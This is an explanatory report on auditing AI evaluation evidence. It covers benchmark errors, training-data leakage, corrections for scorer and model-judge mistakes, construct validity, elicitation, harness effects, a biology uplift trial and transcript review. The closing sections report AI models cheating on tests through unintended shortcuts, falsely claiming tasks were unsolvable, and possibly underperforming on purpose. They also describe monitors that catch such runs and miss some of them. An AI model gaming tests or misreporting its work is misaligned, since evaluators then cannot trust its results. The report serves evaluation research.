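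This audit found errors in both directions. Some tests had such low coverage that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark also suggests that models can pass broken tasks. That rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count at most 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to match strict tests, and others may be incomplete solutions that got past loose ones. Deleting the broken tasks could therefore move a model's score up or down. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

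### The FrontierMath correction

Test data can also contain errors when every question has a single right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part, had errors in 19 of its 50 problems.

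Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore mostly made models look less capable than they were. This had little effect on comparisons between models, but it considerably weakened any claim about what a particular model could not do.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported an earlier audit, in which second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Random sampling is the right way to choose which problems to audit, yet the later figure was about eight times higher. Part of the gap may come from problems that Epoch AI added after 2024, or from a different definition of an error. More likely, reviewers miss errors in problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. If 42% of the problems in the 2024 sample had errors,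 the reviewers caught only about one in eight of the flawed problems. A narrow confidence interval around the 5% figure would not have revealed that they were missing errors.

The organisations behind these audits also have an interest in the results. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified and competes on both programming benchmarks, and it describes no independent check in its accounts of the two audits. Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark, which it developed with OpenAI's funding. All three audits found faults in benchmarks that their auditors had built or recommended, which is some evidence of the auditors' honesty. But the main conclusion, that models are better than their scores suggested, also suits OpenAI because it sells models.

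### Leakage into training data

A test item has leaked if the model was exposed to it, or to its answer, before the test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum of ways a model can draw on existing work. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data, and only this is contamination in the usual sense. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

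OpenAI's other argument against SWE-bench Verified was contamination. The first sign was that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail it could have learned from the published release notes.

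OpenAI then looked for leaked knowledge more systematically. For every task in the benchmark, it gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests, and had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce reference solutions or details of the problem text for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a line of code that validates usernames.

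This is good evidence that leakage happened, but it does not measure the effect on scores. OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks, and a model might remember a solution it could have worked out anyway. A failed probe is only weak evidence against leakage, since a model can benefit from having seen a solution even if nobody can get it to recite the text.

Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed items of equal difficulty is a better way to measure the effect. FrontierMath allows such a comparison. Besiroglu and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and had access to their statements and solutions, except for 50 randomly chosen solutions that Epoch AI withheld. If a model solved about 80% of both the 50 problems with withheld solutions and the other 250, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the comparison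 would reveal only a large effect.

Leakage can also happen during the test. An agent with web access may find the original dataset or a page that reprints part of a problem, according to an Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Auditors can look for this in the agent's record of searches and downloads.

Leakage of test data into training usually raises scores, and whether that is dangerous depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model lacks some ability, higher scores make it harder to support, which errs on the side of safety. But if developers trained a model on the same harmful requests that testers use, it becomes too easy to support a claim that the model refuses such requests in general.

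Unsolved problems offer some protection against contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and required each solution in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. They do not claim that controlled testing removes contamination, since a solution may draw on existing literature to an unknown degree. People must also judge whether each formal statement matches the intended problem because, as Epoch AI points out, a checked proof is trustworthy only if it does. AI systems formalised 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

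### Correcting for a scorer's mistakes

Faults in the testing setup can be mistaken for the model's behaviour. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI got very different results for the same model depending on which company hosted it, partly because some hosts returned empty or truncated responses. An empty response counts as a wrong answer in a mathematics test, but in a test with harmful requests a careless scorer would count it as a refusal, making the model look safer than it is.

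Even a scorer that works as designed makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some bad answers and wrongly flags some good ones. If testers know how often each happens, they can correct the failure rate. Let p be the true share of bad answers, h the scorer's hit rate (the share of bad answers that it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of good answers that it flags). The flagged answers consist of caught bad answers and false alarms, so the share of all answers that the scorer flags is

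q = ph + (1 − p)f.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (h − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It works only if the scorer flags a larger share of bad answers (h) than of good ones (f).

Suppose a scorer flags 12 of a model's 1,000 answers. To find its error rates, testers gave it 50 answers that they knew to be bad, of which it caught 40, and 200 that they knew to be good, of which it wrongly flagged 2. Then q = 1.2%, h = 80% and f = 1%, and the corrected failure rate is

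(0.012 − 0.010) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.0025, or about 0.25%.

The raw figure of 1.2% was almost five times too high. Among 1,000 mostly good answers, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10 false flags, so only about 2 of the 12 flags were real failures. When failures are rare, false alarms tend to outnumber misses. With these error rates, the scorer overstates true failure rates below about 4.8% and understates higher ones.

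But 2 false alarms in 200 answers is very little information. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%, and the corrected failure rate changes a great deal within it:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.35% |
| 0.5% | 0.88% |
| 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 1.2% or more | 0% |

If the false-alarm rate is above 1.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that false alarms alone could explain all 12 flags. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate therefore allows a corrected rate anywhere from zero to over 1%. Uncertainty about the hit rate matters much less, because its interval of 66% to 90% moves the corrected rate only between 0.31% and 0.22%. The testers would therefore learn more from another 1,000 good answers than from another 1,000 bad ones.

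An easier solution in this case is for people to read the 12 flagged answers. If they confirm that 2 are bad, dividing by the 80% hit rate gives 2.5 bad answers per 1,000, the same 0.25%, but the calculation no longer depends on the false-alarm rate. With the hit rate taken as 80%, the 95% interval is now about 0.03% to 0.9%. At the lowest plausible hit rate, the upper limit is about 1.1%.

Either way, the result depends on the scorer catching the same share of failures in the real test as it did among the 50 known bad answers. Testers often choose clear examples for such sets. If the scorer catches 80% of those but only 40% of the subtler failures the model produces, 2 confirmed failures imply 5 in 1,000.

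### Model judges

For open-ended answers, the scorer is often another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, found that such judges can prefer longer answers, or answers in a particular position when they compare two, and reported signs that some favour their own answers. These biases make it risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct another model's scores. If the second model writes longer answers, the judge may miss more of its failures, and the corrected scores will then overstate its performance.

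*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), by Chungpa Lee, Thomas Zeng and colleagues, applies the correction above to model judges. Their confidence interval includes uncertainty from both the test and the judge's measured error rates. They also propose a way to divide a limited number of human labels between good and bad answers, with more labels going to the group where they reduce uncertainty most.

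Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need separate sets of known good and bad answers. The judge scores a large number of answers, and people also score a small random sample from the same source. The estimate is

the judge's average on the large set + the average of (human score − judge's score) on the small set.

The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. This works whatever pattern the judge's errors follow, provided that the small sample is random and the human scores are correct.

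Suppose a judge flags 5.6% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 500, the judge flags 30, and people find 25 bad answers, 20 of which the judge had flagged. The judge therefore made 10 false alarms and 5 misses, and its rate on the sample was 1 percentage point too high. Subtracting that point from 5.6% gives a corrected estimate of 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 6.2%. The 500 human scores alone would give 5.0%, with an interval from 3.1% to 6.9%.

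That is a modest gain from 10,000 machine scores. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 15 disagreements in the small sample, so scoring a million more answers by machine would barely help. A later version of the method, PPI++ (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), multiplies the judge's scores by a weight that the testers calculate from the data. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human scores. In this example the weight is about 0.6, and the interval narrows to about 3.4% to 6.1%, which is about as narrow as nearly 1,000 human scores would give without the judge.

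Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This seriously limits tests of the newest models, because there may be no judge that is clearly better than the model under test.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and identifies conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They can be more precise partly because they use the human scores as direct evidence about the failure rate, whereas the older correction uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates. The older correction still has a practical advantage, because testers can reuse one set of known answers for many tests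 if they assume that the judge's error rates are the same in each test.

Rare failures make it hard to estimate how many bad answers a judge misses. If a model gives 1 bad answer in 400, a random sample of 500 will contain only about one. Testers can learn more from the same effort by reading every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm that 20 of them are bad. They then read 500 of the 9,900 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged answers could still be bad. That is about 59 answers, roughly three times as many as the judge caught. Lowering that limit to about 10 would require reading 3,000 unflagged answers and finding no bad ones.

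## Checks on whether the test measures what the claim is about

A test with correct labels and an accurate scorer can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and supports the claim with a test in which the model solved only 4 of 40 hacking puzzles. Auditors could confirm all 40 results and still not know whether a model that is bad at these puzzles could materially help a novice with an attack.

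Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In the example, the construct is how much the model could help a novice attacker, and the puzzle score is a stand-in for it.

### Content, predictive and convergent validity

A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Hacking puzzles cover technical skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, but a novice may also need help understanding an error message or writing a convincing phishing email. If none of the 40 puzzles involves this kind of help, a low score leaves part of the claim untested. Experts can look for such gaps by listing the steps of an attack and checking which steps the tasks cover.

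Predictive validity means that scores predict what happens outside the test. If the puzzle scores have predictive validity, novices who use a high-scoring model should get further in a realistic attack than novices who use a low-scoring one. Testing this requires an expensive experiment with people, preferably using several models.

Convergent validity means that scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct. If another organisation's cyber test ranks the same models very differently, at least one of the two tests is probably measuring something other than cyber ability. Researchers also look for discriminant validity, which means that scores agree less closely with those from tests of different constructs. If scores on cyber puzzles correlate as strongly with mathematics scores as with other cyber scores, the puzzles may mostly measure general ability. A low score would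 still give some support to a claim that a model can't hack, since a generally weak model is probably weak at hacking too, but the test would be a poor guide to a model trained specifically on hacking.

Studies of agreement between tests usually compare rankings, while a safety claim is about an absolute level. Two tests can rank ten models identically even though one places all ten below the danger threshold and the other places them all above it. Correcting FrontierMath raised every model's score but barely changed the ranking. Agreement between rankings can therefore support the choice of tasks, but it does little to justify the pass mark.

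### How published benchmarks compare

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

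Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, all the test items came from whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, but Bean and colleagues counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

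Building a benchmark from convenient data can cause subtle problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on a benchmark built from that exam would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review's percentages are fairly rough. Pairs of reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review, which supply much of the evidence for claims about new models.

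Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks agree by running 53 models on 56 of them, 39 about safety. They dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, gave fairly consistent rankings, but those for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative.

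A developer could therefore make a model look good or bad at refusing harmful requests by choosing a different refusal benchmark. Because a word like "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours, Desai and colleagues do not take the weak correlations as proof of poor design. If it does, a safety claim has to specify which behaviour it is about. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises the same issue for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. HarmBench can measure a tendency to refuse only if there is a single such tendency.

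Scoring format also affected the rankings. Sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or a model judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Two safety tests may therefore agree because their model judges have the same biases. Agreement between tests with different scoring methods is much better evidence.

BBQ, a test of social bias, may measure the wrong construct. Many of its questions ask which of two people has some trait when the text does not say, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can get these questions wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer could probably raise the score by improving the model's reasoning without making it less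 biased. The researchers also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Many tests also use a different conversation format from the one the claim is about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 68% of the safety benchmarks in its 2026 survey use isolated, single-turn exchanges. A novice attacker would come back with error messages and follow-up questions, so a single-turn test misses much of what the cyber claim is about.

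### From a cyber risk to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning that connects a model's performance on hacking puzzles to its ability to carry out real attacks. The template is joint work by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers an inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept and do not apply it to a real model.

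The argument starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000, uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model provides "uplift" if it raises this person to the level of a more skilled attacker. The next level up is a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

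Nobody can safely test this on a real power station, so the evaluators choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a prepared computer system. A program can mark the answers. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them, and each has a pass mark based on how well apprentices do. The evaluators choose a set-up, such as an AI agent with occasional human help, and run the test.

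If the agent scores below both pass marks, the argument runs back up from the score to the risk. Each step needs its own secondary evidence:

| Step | What has to be true | Secondary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From cyber risk to risk models | The chosen scenarios include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Outside review of the scenarios, and advice from national cyber authorities about unpublished methods |
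| From risk model to proxy tasks | A model that fails the challenges would be little help in the real attack | Expert comparison of the challenges with real attacks, and experiments |
| From proxy tasks to pass mark | The pass mark separates apprentices from non-experts | Scores of real apprentices and non-experts who have only internet search |
| From proxy tasks to set-up | The test covers the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert review of the set-ups, including agents and people working with the model |
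| From set-up to score | The run had no serious errors, and more effort would not have raised the score | Independent review of the results and transcripts, and records of elicitation |

The audits of faulty tasks described earlier belong mainly to the last row. They don't address the other four rows, so a set of challenges with no faults may still not measure what the claim is about.

The first step relies on an argument by Goemans and colleagues that if a model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This seems doubtful for language models, though it is reasonable for people, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones. Models' strengths are less predictable, and a model that fails at a task people find easy may succeed at one they find hard.

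The pass mark is hard to set because volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. If the evaluators recruit unusually good apprentices, they will set the mark too high, and a dangerous model could score below it. The definition of uplift is also narrow. A model that lets a non-expert attack a hundred targets instead of one, at the same level of skill, does not count as providing uplift. Goemans and colleagues say that future versions should account for the scale and frequency of attacks.

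They also list defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. Outside experts can help by checking the choice of tasks, ideally before anyone has seen the model's scores.

Some models are now too capable for this argument. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which go up to 12 hours. Those scores cannot support a claim of inability, although they do not prove that either model could help a novice attack a power station. The developer would need harder proxy tasks or a different argument, such as one about safeguards.

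### Elicitation

A low score supports a claim of inability only if serious effort would not have raised the score. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't complete a challenge. If it fails ten independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. Even if the true rate is only 1%, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

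A fixed computing budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so it can also make a model look incapable of the long attacks that matter most to a safety claim. One AISI test, a simulated network called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes other AISI work, in which models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

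A simple check is to run the test at several token budgets. Suppose a model solves 12% of the challenges with 1 million tokens, 19% with 3 million and 27% with 10 million, and the pass mark is 40%. The score rises by 7 or 8 percentage points each time the budget roughly triples, so the model would reach the pass mark at around 70 million tokens if the trend continued. A score of 27% at all three budgets would be much stronger evidence that the model can't pass, although better tools or prompts might still raise its score.

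How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on the attacker in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers, but for the most capable ones they want the best methods known, including fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Evaluators should be careful with the lower standard, because a non-expert who could not build a good hacking agent might download one that an expert has published. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators monitor public leaderboards to see which methods work best.

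The most useful evidence of effort is a detailed record of what the evaluators tried. They should improve the prompts and tools on a separate set of practice tasks until further work barely improves the results, and an independent reviewer should read transcripts of the failures. If the agent failed because a tool crashed or it ran out of tokens, the result is weak evidence of what it can do. A pass mark set well below the danger level also helps, because it leaves room for improvements that the evaluators missed.

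Developers' policies do not always give enough detail to judge this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy 75% for explaining how its elicitation matched the efforts of potential attackers. The policy listed methods such as fine-tuning, but the raters wanted specifics like how much computing power the developer would use for it.

Even if a method of eliciting capabilities has a good record, a better one may exist. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found hidden capabilities in models long after their release. A model might also underperform deliberately, which calls for different checks.

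### One model on two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the history the model can see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can change a result. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

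In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

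| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 points when both use low effort.

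The better set-up was also cheaper at maximum effort, where the test cost about $17,000 on the Provider Adapter and $26,000 on the Standard harness. The amount spent on a test is therefore poor evidence of good elicitation. On the Standard harness, the model also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so evaluators have to try several settings rather than assume that more effort gives a higher score.

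OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

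The right harness depends on the claim. ARC Prize compares models from different companies on the Standard harness, which treats them all alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports instead compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, both from the Standard harness.

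For a claim that a model can't do something, the higher score is the relevant one, because an attacker with access to the model could use the same features. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the pass mark were 70%, the score from the Standard harness would have supported a claim of inability that the score from the Provider Adapter disproved. The gap between the scores is probably unusually large on this benchmark, because the games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. The harness would affect scores much less on a test with short, separate questions.

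### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests, which has raised concern that the models could help novices make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) examined the predictive validity of such tests by measuring whether access to the models helped novices do related work in a physical laboratory.

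The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to both language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

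The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models lowering the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raising it to about 17%.

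Other results suggest a modest benefit. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

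The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. These forecasts were too high, which is a reason for caution about the cyber template, because it relies on expert judgement at several steps.

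How participants used the models may also have limited the result. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

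### What the null result can support now

The trial gives some evidence that written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help novices in a laboratory. A claim that a model cannot give such help needs evidence that a low score means little help. The trial cannot provide that evidence, because all its main models scored well on biology tests. It also left out parts of the real task, since the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials.

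The result also can't show that the models of late 2026 provide little help. Many participants got stuck on assembling DNA, partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer errors in this kind of work, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A developer could still use the trial to support a claim about a new but weaker model if it showed, with equally thorough elicitation, that the model is no better than the trial's models on the relevant tests. Even then, the evidence would not rule out a substantial increase in success. The internet group's results will stay useful for longer because they do not depend on any model version. They can help researchers plan the next trial, although that trial would still need its own control group.

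That trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with a one-sided 5% test. Researchers would also need to work quickly, because developers had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results, six months after the last session.

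## Checks on how the system behaved during the test

A well-designed test can still mislead if the model does not attempt the tasks. AISI found such a case when it ran nine language models on 71 hacking challenges, ten times each, and analysed the records of all 6,390 attempts. One model did almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its 710 attempts. It typically entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, so they counted as wrong answers. It called this tool 60,000 times in total. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the challenges it had refused.

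Refusals can hide a lot of ability. Suppose a model solves 20% of all its attempts and refuses another 30%. If the refused attempts were no harder than the rest, it would have solved about 29% without refusals. If it could have solved all of them, the figure would be 50%. The recorded score of 20% would therefore give little support to a claim that the model stays below a pass mark of 25%.

Evaluators call the record of an attempt a transcript. It contains the task instructions, the model's comments, its tool calls and their output, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote before acting. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn transcripts into data. The paper sometimes calls the original task scores "primary" and the results of later log analysis "secondary", which is close to Herd and Burton's usage.

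### Choosing which runs to read

Many of AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, so people can read only a sample and have to search the rest with software. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading passes as well as failures, runs that came close to a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since these may have involved shortcuts. AISI's reviewers started with failed attempts at ten tasks, which was a reasonable way to find refusals and bugs but could not reveal passes that should not have counted.

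When reviewers read a larger share of some kinds of runs than of others, they have to reweight what they find. Suppose a test has 900 failures and 100 passes, and reviewers read 90 of the failures and 50 of the passes. They find broken tools in 9 failures and cheating in 5 passes, which are 6.4% and 3.6% of the transcripts they read. But they read one failure in ten and one pass in two, so the estimates for the whole test are 90 runs with broken tools (9%) and 10 passes that involved cheating (1%).

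### What reviewers record

Reviewers sort each run by what happened in it. The right response often depends on the safety claim:

| What happened | Typical sign | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | "Command not found", timeouts, cut-off output | Repair the tool and rerun |
| Misunderstanding | The model follows a different but reasonable reading of the task | Clarify the task and rerun |
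| Refusal | The model declines or avoids the task | Keep it for a claim about safeguards; rerun without refusals for a claim of inability |
| Giving up | The model stops with much of its budget left | Improve the elicitation and rerun |
| Cheating | The model uses a shortcut that the evaluators did not intend | Mark it as a failure, or close the loophole and rerun |
| True failure | The model makes a real attempt with working tools and fails | Keep the score |

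Cheating is probably the hardest of these to define. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model meant to break a rule. Some cases are still difficult. If a model gets into a simulated network in a way the evaluator didn't plan for, and the same method would work on a real network, the "cheat" is evidence of a dangerous ability.

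In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals after scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, were unexpectedly low. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others with different wording. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples, it was 99.0% accurate when compared with a researcher's labels.

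While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to cover this, then tested the revised classifier on the same validation set. A fresh set would have been a better check, because they had changed the classifier after seeing its mistakes.

For categories that need more judgement, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human reviewers. Ideally, these reviewers do not see the classifier's output or know what result the researchers expect. A common measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

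κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two reviewers look for cheating in 200 transcripts. Both flag 8, both clear 180, and each flags 6 that the other clears. They agree on 94% of the transcripts, but because each flags 7%, they would agree on 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%, by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.54. The reviewers agree on just 8 of the 20 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, so they need a clearer definition of cheating. Even a high kappa would not prove that they were right, since both could overlook the same subtle exploit.

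### Changing the scores

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, reviews transcripts of an agent's runs before it publishes a result. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. The agent attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people then check the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores.

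Cheating in a few runs can substantially change a test's result. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Marking those 14 runs, less than 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

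METR also read failed runs and found seven tasks with problems, such as ambiguous instructions. Removing these tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it examined only failures.

The monitor may have missed some cheating. It had caught 95% of known examples from other models, and at that rate it would have missed about one case here. But people had already noticed those examples, and new kinds of cheating may be harder to spot.

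To test such monitors, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts labelled for cheating, deliberate underperformance and other behaviour that threatens the validity of a test. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. If 80% of cases were caught, the 14 confirmed cases would imply that three or four more went undetected. METR does not consider good performance on MALT enough to show that a monitor can detect real-world risks, partly because the collection has few natural examples and they lack variety.

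The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, has several language models review each transcript. According to CAISI, each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the reported results include detections with an average score of at least 5. NIST found that the reviews became more reliable when the models also received the intended solution, which makes an unintended one easier to recognise.

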